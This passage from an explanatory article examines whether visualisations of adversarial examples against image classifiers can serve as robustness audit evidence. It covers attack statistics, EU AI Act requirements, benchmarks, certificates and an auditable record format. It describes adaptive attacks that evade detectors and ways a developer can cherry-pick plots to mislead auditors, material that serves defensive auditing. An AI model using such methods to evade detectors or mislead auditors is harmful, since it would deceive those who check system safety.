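The linear classifier from the first section gives a rough idea of how much more an attacker has to change an image to control its point on the plot. Its boundary is 1.62 away from the benign image. Suppose the plot is also linear, with two random perpendicular axes that keep true distances. To cross the boundary without moving the point, the attacker has to avoid only two of 3,072 directions, which increases the necessary change by less than 0.1%. To cross the boundary and move the point a distance of 5 across the plot, the attacker has to change the image by about √(1.62² + 5²), or 5.26.

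A linear plot that separated the classes well would therefore make the attack much harder. But PCA, which is linear, separated the CIFAR-10 classes poorly. Projections that separate them well usually stretch space or depend on the classifier's features, so a small change to the image can move its point a long way.

Even an ordinary attack can change both an image's label and its place on the map. The FGSM and BIM attacks in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* were designed only to change the label, but they also changed the internal features used to make the map, so most of the attacked images landed in the wrong cluster on parametric UMAP.

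Neither that study nor the one by Fujiwara and colleagues, which involved no image classifier, deliberately tried to fool a classifier and control the image's position on the map at the same time. An attacker could do both with existing methods, because parametric UMAP has gradients and choosing a position adds only two conditions, one for each coordinate. Feature matching may also work on any smooth map of internal features.

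### Maps that show their own errors

Researchers have proposed several ways to make projections less misleading. The simplest is to publish a quality score with each map, such as the label agreement of DeepView or the map accuracy of ShapDBM. A low score, such as the 25.3% for SVHN, makes a bad map quick to spot. But these scores cover only places where there are real images, because nobody knows what the correct image would be in the gaps. According to the paper on ensembles, quality scores for projections are also easy to manipulate.

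A score for the whole map is little help in judging one suspicious image. A defender can instead project the image, rebuild it from its position on the map, and measure how much the result differs from the original. In the three-pixel example, the difference is 0.06, which reveals the change that the map hides. This is unlikely to work on photographs with current methods of inverting the projection. If the rebuilt version of a benign photograph hardly resembles the original, the reconstruction error will obscure an adversarial change too small to see.

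Machado and colleagues overlay errors on the plot where they occur, so a reader can see which borders lie in heavily stretched areas and which confident regions are far from the training data. Jung and colleagues similarly use ghost points to show the effect of randomness. If a point's ghosts scatter across the plot, its position is not meaningful.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* combines many runs of a projection by aligning the plots and taking the median position of each point. An ellipse around each point can show how far it moves between runs. The median plots scored about as well as individual ones on most quality measures. Because some false patterns appear in run after run, the paper also tests adding a little random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without greatly affecting quality.

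An ensemble could prevent an analyst from flagging a benign image that happened to land alone in one run. It would not help with an adversarial image that lands in the wrong cluster in every run. The researchers have not yet tested which of their plots help people draw better conclusions.

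## Whether such plots can serve as audit evidence

An audit tests a particular claim about a model, and some claims about robustness are stronger than others. The table lists three that an auditor may encounter, with the evidence for and against each.

| Claim | Evidence that can establish it | Evidence that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No change of up to 4/255 alters the label of this image | A formal certificate, which is a mathematical proof for that image | One altered image within the budget |
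| A named set of attacks, limited to 4/255, fools the classifier on at most half of all images | A run of those attacks on a random sample of images | The same run |
| A detector flags at least 90% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 1% | Benign images for the false alarm rate, and a proof covering every attack for the detection rate | An adaptive attack that evades the detector more than 10% of the time |

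Nobody has such a proof for most detectors, so the usual evidence for a detection rate is that good adaptive attacks have failed. The table omits plots because a plot does not establish any of these claims, though it can help an auditor find an image that refutes one.

### One altered image against any number of clean plots

A single exception disproves the claim that no change within the budget alters an image's label. Suppose a cross-section around a photograph of a deer contains a region that the model labels "truck". If any point in that region is a valid image within the budget, the claim is false, no matter how many other cross-sections show only "deer".

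The auditor should still test the image itself by building it at that grid point, rounding it to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary file, measuring how far it is from the original and running the classifier on it. A grid point may lie outside the valid pixel range, and rounding can undo an attack. On a decision map, the image may also be far from any real photograph. Once the altered image has passed these checks, the evidence is the original and altered image files, which anyone can run through the classifier without needing the plot.

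Clean plots cannot establish the claim in the same way. In the linear example, the boundary is 1.62 away in L2 distance. Suppose the budget is 2 and an auditor plots planes through two random directions. A plane contains an adversarial image within the budget only if some direction in it makes an angle with the weight vector w whose cosine is at least 1.62/2, or 0.81. In d dimensions, the chance of this is

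(1 − 0.81²)^((d − 2)/2)

With d = 3,072, the probability is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰. A thousand clean plots of this kind are therefore barely stronger evidence than one, while a single gradient step finds the adversarial image.

A plot is more informative if its plane contains the gradient or the direction of an attack. But if such a plot looks clean, it mainly shows that the attack failed, which may be due to gradient masking rather than robustness.

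Claims about rates are harder to refute. If a developer claims that a detector flags 90% of attacks, one missed image is consistent with the claim. An auditor who evades the detector in 20 of 100 attempts on randomly chosen images has much stronger evidence against the claim, because a detector that missed only 10% of attacks would miss 20 or more in about 2 of every 1,000 such audits.

### What 300 failed attacks show

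Suppose an attack fails on all 300 images in a random sample. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an attack fails on all 300 images tested, then with 95% confidence it succeeds on at most about 1% of images. The limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 10% for 30 images and 0.1% for 3,000. A few successes raise the limit quickly, and four in 300, a rate of 1.3%, give an upper limit of about 3%.

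The trials have to be independent, and the images have to be a random sample of those the system will receive. Running PGD from 300 starting points on one photograph does not count as 300 independent trials, because all the runs share the photograph and tend to end at nearly the same loss. The 10,201 grid points of a cross-section are not independent trials either.

The limit also applies only to the attack that was run and the settings used. The log-odds detector caught nearly all PGD images but none from the later attack that matched logits over noisy copies. Testing more PGD images would have given a more precise detection rate for PGD, but it would not have shown that the detector would fail against the later attack.

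Even for the attack tested, a low average success rate may offer little assurance. An attack that works on 0.5% of images has a 22% chance of failing on all 300, yet an attacker with a copy of the model can try it privately on 1,000 photographs, expect five successes, and submit only one of those. A limit of 1% is therefore more reassuring where the attacker cannot choose the image, such as when a fixed camera takes it.

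### What the law and the standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, their technical solutions must also include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples.

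Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use, but it does not explicitly require a figure for accuracy under attack. It also does not set an attack budget, a test or a pass mark, and it does not mention plots or other visual evidence.

The article's terms differ from those of machine-learning research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "robustness" in the Act covers unintended errors and faults, while deliberate attacks fall under "cybersecurity". A developer who offers a plot of adversarial images as evidence of robustness is therefore probably addressing the cybersecurity requirement.

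Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 applies to whole AI systems, whereas researchers mostly study models. A cross-section of a neural network omits the camera, the image compression and any detector in front of the network, all of which can change whether an attack works.

The Act requires an appropriate level of protection, so one adversarial image would probably not prove a breach, though it would refute a developer's claim that no such image exists. Compliance depends more on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they could do.

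These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as creditworthiness assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

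Standards will fill in much of the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it follows a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. It is then up to public authorities to show that the system does not comply. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, but according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) it covers the quality management systems required by Article 17, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

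The relevant standards are unfinished. The most important may be prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, because the Act treats adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity matter. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists it as under development, along with a standard on evaluating computer vision, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page records that the draft went out for formal comment in May 2026. An earlier plan, described in ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, combined robustness and accuracy in one standard. Robustness now has its own part in the series, and the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a start date of 4 August 2026.

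The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page describes its purpose as helping users "to prove robustness properties". Part 3 covers statistical methods and was a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). Neither description mentions visual evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. It defines terms and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it is voluntary and sets no test that a model must pass. The main defences it describes against adversarial inputs are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, none of which requires a person to read a plot.

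Companies already sell plots for compliance work. Numalis, a French company that helped to write the ISO/IEC 24029 series, offers software for meeting Article 15 that includes a "robustness map". The map colours each validation image on a scale from blue (stable) to yellow (unstable) and gives a number for a selected image. If that number comes from a proof, an auditor can check the proof and use the map as an index to the results. The company's slides are marketing material and present the map as a guide to improving a model, so they are not evidence that a regulator would accept it.

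### Where a plot helps

Plots are most useful for deciding what to test next. Tramèr and colleagues used a jagged loss surface to work out why an attack was failing and how to fix it. A decision map of house numbers showed that a classifier treated light and dark digits as separate groups.

A single accuracy figure can hide how a classifier's errors are spread across classes. Two classifiers may each be 50% accurate under attack, though one fails on half the images of every class and the other fails on every image of five classes out of ten. The difference matters a great deal if one of those five classes is "stop sign". A plot can reveal the pattern, and a table of accuracy by class can then confirm it.

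*ATVis* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this kind of diagnosis. The tool follows a network through adversarial training and displays changes in the whole model, clusters of images and single images. Zhu and colleagues interviewed two experts before designing it, and both considered accuracy under attack insufficient as the only measure of robustness. That accuracy does not show which images changed label during training, or how far each one is from the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the tool through case studies, which can show that it leads users to interesting patterns, but not how often they reach correct conclusions.

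Plots can also explain attacks to people who have never studied them. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) tested AdvEx, a teaching tool that projects the internal features of two classifiers onto a plane. The points move and change colour as the user makes an attack stronger, and clicking a point shows the original image, the added noise and the altered image.

You et al. recruited 12 people from a university who knew some machine learning but little about adversarial attacks. The participants took a quiz, used the tool to study FGSM on CIFAR-10, and then took a longer quiz. They had up to 30 minutes with the tool and used it for about 16 on average. The researchers left two people out of the main analysis because they had done badly on basic questions about machine learning.

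| Average quiz score, 10 participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on material taught by AdvEx | 50% | 93% |
| Basic questions on machine learning | 85% | 82.5% |

The improvement on the taught material was large and statistically significant, and it remained when the two excluded people were counted. All participants agreed that they had learned about adversarial attacks. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AdvEx teaches better than reading a textbook for 16 minutes. Five of the second quiz's fifteen questions on the taught material had also been in the first quiz, so participants may have known what to look for.

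The study measured learning and enjoyment. Participants did not have to decide whether an unfamiliar image was adversarial, and the tool shows which images have been attacked. The ATVis case studies did not measure this skill either, so neither project provides evidence that people can spot an adaptive attack by reading a plot.

You and colleagues also warn that teaching tools can mislead. They worry that an older tool gives learners a "false sense of security" about recognising attacks because it shows MNIST digits with easily visible changes. A clean scatter plot of ordinary attacks could have the same effect on an auditor.

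A simple, direct test would be to give auditors plots of benign images, ordinary attacks and adaptive attacks in random order, with the same instructions for all, and count how many of each they flag. Fifty benign plots would be too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if an auditor flagged none of them, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate at about 6%.

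### Choosing plots after seeing the results

A developer can mislead an auditor without falsifying anything by making many plots and submitting the most favorable one. For a cross-section, choosing the plane is often enough to mislead. In the linear example, an accurate plot could make the boundary look twice as far away or leave it out.

A developer can choose a projection's random seed, settings and coordinates. Suppose the developer has five benign and five adversarial images, and a projection whose coordinates are unrelated to which images are adversarial. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten images get the lowest values on a coordinate, and two of these separate the groups perfectly. Each projection therefore has a 2/252, or 0.8%, chance of separating them perfectly by luck. If the developer tries 100 independent projections, the chance that at least one does so is 55%.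 An auditor who receives only that projection would see what looks like a convincing detector.

The choice of attack can matter even more. Yu, Hu and colleagues reported how far their detection rate fell when they changed only the attack's learning rate, but a developer could truthfully report the best figure alone. The headline result of *Attack as Defense* comes from the only setting in which the attack did nothing to evade the detector.

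A researcher can make the same selection in good faith by adjusting a plot until it "works", and may not remember how many versions they tried. Developers can also manipulate learned projections directly, as the attack on the wine data showed.

An auditor can prevent much of this by controlling the order of events. The developer first fixes the model, the detector and the rule for reading the plot, then gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone edits them. The auditor chooses the test images and the random seed only after receiving the hash. If several seeds are necessary, the developer submits the results for all of them.

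### Benchmarks and certificates

Robustness benchmarks already remove some of these choices by fixing the images, the perturbation budget and the attack. The EasyRobust toolkit of Mao and colleagues runs AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that needs only the classifier's outputs, and an image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. The following results are for adversarially trained networks.

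| Network | Accuracy on benign images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.1% | 47.4% |
| Swin-S | 73.4% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.5% | 41.0% |

With 5,000 images, the sampling error on the figures under attack is about ±1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the gap between the first two networks is too small to conclude much from. The figures are also upper limits on the real accuracy under changes of 4/255, because a better attack could only lower them. They still support a much clearer conclusion than the class map in the same toolkit, which covers two directions around one image.

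AutoAttack runs four attacks on the classifier, and none of them accounts for a detector in front of it. A good score can support a claim about the classifier under those attacks, but a claim about a detector also needs an adaptive attack.

A certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. In the linear example, no change of up to ε can push the score below 0.9 − 30.72ε. At ε = 4/255 this bound is 0.42, which is above zero, so no change within that budget can flip the label. For a deep network, verification software replaces the image with a shape that contains every permitted version of it and computes what each layer could output. The software certifies the image if every possible final output gives the right label.

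These calculations overestimate the range of outputs, so they can fail to certify a safe image. Suppose a score is a − b + 0.1, where a and b are both copies of one pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The real score is always 0.1. A method that tracks the ranges of a and b separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − b, and −0.1 to 0.3 for the score. Because the score's range includes negative values, the method cannot guarantee the label. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the range is too wide to be useful, and more exact methods take too long on large networks.

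Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least p (above one half), no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 300 noisy copies of an image get the label that a separate first batch had picked out. The rule of three then puts p above 0.99 with 95% confidence, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and R is 0.58. In this case the rule of three leads to a guarantee against every attack within that distance, because the mathematics links the share of noisy copies to the distance from the boundary. No such link exists for a cross-section of an ordinary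 network. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the network's label for the original image, and the noise usually costs some accuracy.

Certified detection instead proves that every altered version of an image within the budget either keeps the correct label or triggers the detector. Suppose a detector for the linear classifier flags every score between −0.1 and 0.1. A change of 8/255 can lower a score of 0.9 only as far as −0.06, so any version with a wrong label is flagged. The certificate holds for changes up to 8.3/255, compared with 7.5/255 for the classifier alone. However, the detector also flags benign images with scores in the flagged range.

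Guarantees for real networks still reduce accuracy, and both certified systems that Tramèr compared were less than 40% accurate. A certificate also covers only the kind of change specified in its proof, so a proof for small changes to every pixel does not cover a sticker on a road sign. It also does not establish that the original label was right.

### A record that makes a plot checkable

Most detectors have no certificate, so an auditor has to rely on tests. A plot can be part of the evidence if it comes with enough information for someone else to reproduce it and try to refute the claim it supports. The invented example below concerns a detector that flags images with a small edit distance.

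| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector flags at least 90% of attacks with an L2 change of up to 0.5, at a false alarm rate of at most 1% |
| Rule | Flag the image if DeepFool changes its label within an L2 distance of 0.10; the developer fixes this before the auditor picks the images |
| Inputs | 3,000 benign images and 1,000 images to attack, all drawn at random by the auditor; the plot and an accompanying data file include every result |
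| Files | Model weights, code, software versions, random seeds, and all altered images saved as ordinary image files |
| Ordinary attacks | DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, with their settings |
| Adaptive attack | An attack that also raises the edit distance, with its objective, the weights and step sizes tried, and results at several budgets |
| Replication | An outside team reruns the tests and has a fixed period, with full access, to find a better attack |

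Suppose the detector flags 18 of the 3,000 benign images. The false alarm rate is 0.6%, with an upper limit of about 0.9% at 95% confidence, so the false alarm half of the claim holds for images like those in the sample. If the detector also flags 988 of the 1,000 images from DeepFool, a plot of edit distance will show two clearly separated groups. But if the adaptive attack fools the classifier within the budget on all 1,000 images and the detector flags only 130 of them, the detection rate is 13% and the claim is false.

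Fixing the rule before the test stops the developer from moving the threshold to suit the test images. Including every input in the record exposes failures that a selection of typical examples would leave out. The saved images let the auditor confirm that the attacks still work after rounding and stay within the budget. If the adaptive attack fails, the auditor can use the list of settings and the checks already described for adaptive tests to help judge whether it was a serious attempt.

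If a person rather than a program reads the plots, the record should also include the instructions that person followed and their answer for every image. Readers should not know which images are adversarial, and they should see plots from the adaptive attack as well as from ordinary attacks.

The outside team matters because developers have repeatedly failed to break their own detectors. If the record included the code and weights, the team could start attacking immediately instead of first rebuilding the detector. A reward for each successful evasion would give it a reason to keep trying.
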